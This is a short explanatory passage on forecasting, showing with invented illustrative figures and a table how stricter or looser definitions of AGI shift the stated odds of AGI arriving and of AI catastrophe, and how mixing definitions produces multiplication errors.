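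### How a definition moves the odds

A final source of confusion is that people can agree completely about the future and still give different odds for AGI and for catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters agree on the following invented figures for the most capable AI that anyone will have built by 2050. It has a 30% chance of falling short of a typical person, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case; a 40% chance of reaching a typical person's level but not surpassing large groups of experts, with a 5% chance of catastrophe; and a 30% chance of surpassing those groups, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The total chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.3% + 2% + 6% = 8.3%.

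The forecasters can then describe these figures using different definitions of AGI.

| Definition of AGI | Chance that AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Chance of catastrophe with AGI | Chance of catastrophe without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As capable as a typical person, or more | 70% | 11.4% | 8% | 0.3% |
| More capable than large groups of experts | 30% | 20% | 6% | 2.3% |
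| Able to model and control the whole world | 0% | Undefined | 0% | 8.3% |

A stricter definition makes AGI less likely to arrive and, on these figures, more dangerous if it does. Under the whole-world definition, a forecaster can truthfully say there is no chance of an AGI catastrophe, even though the chance of an AI catastrophe is still 8.3%. The estimated danger rises with a stricter definition only because the forecasters think more capable systems are riskier. It could fall if they expected the most capable systems to be the best controlled.

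People make serious errors when they take the chance that AI arrives and the chance that it causes catastrophe from different definitions of AI. Multiplying the 70% chance that human-level AI arrives by the 20% chance of catastrophe from superhuman AI gives 14%, well above the 8.3% that both forecasters accept. Multiplying the 30% chance that superhuman AI arrives by the 11.4% chance of catastrophe from human-level AI gives 3.4%, less than half of 8.3%.
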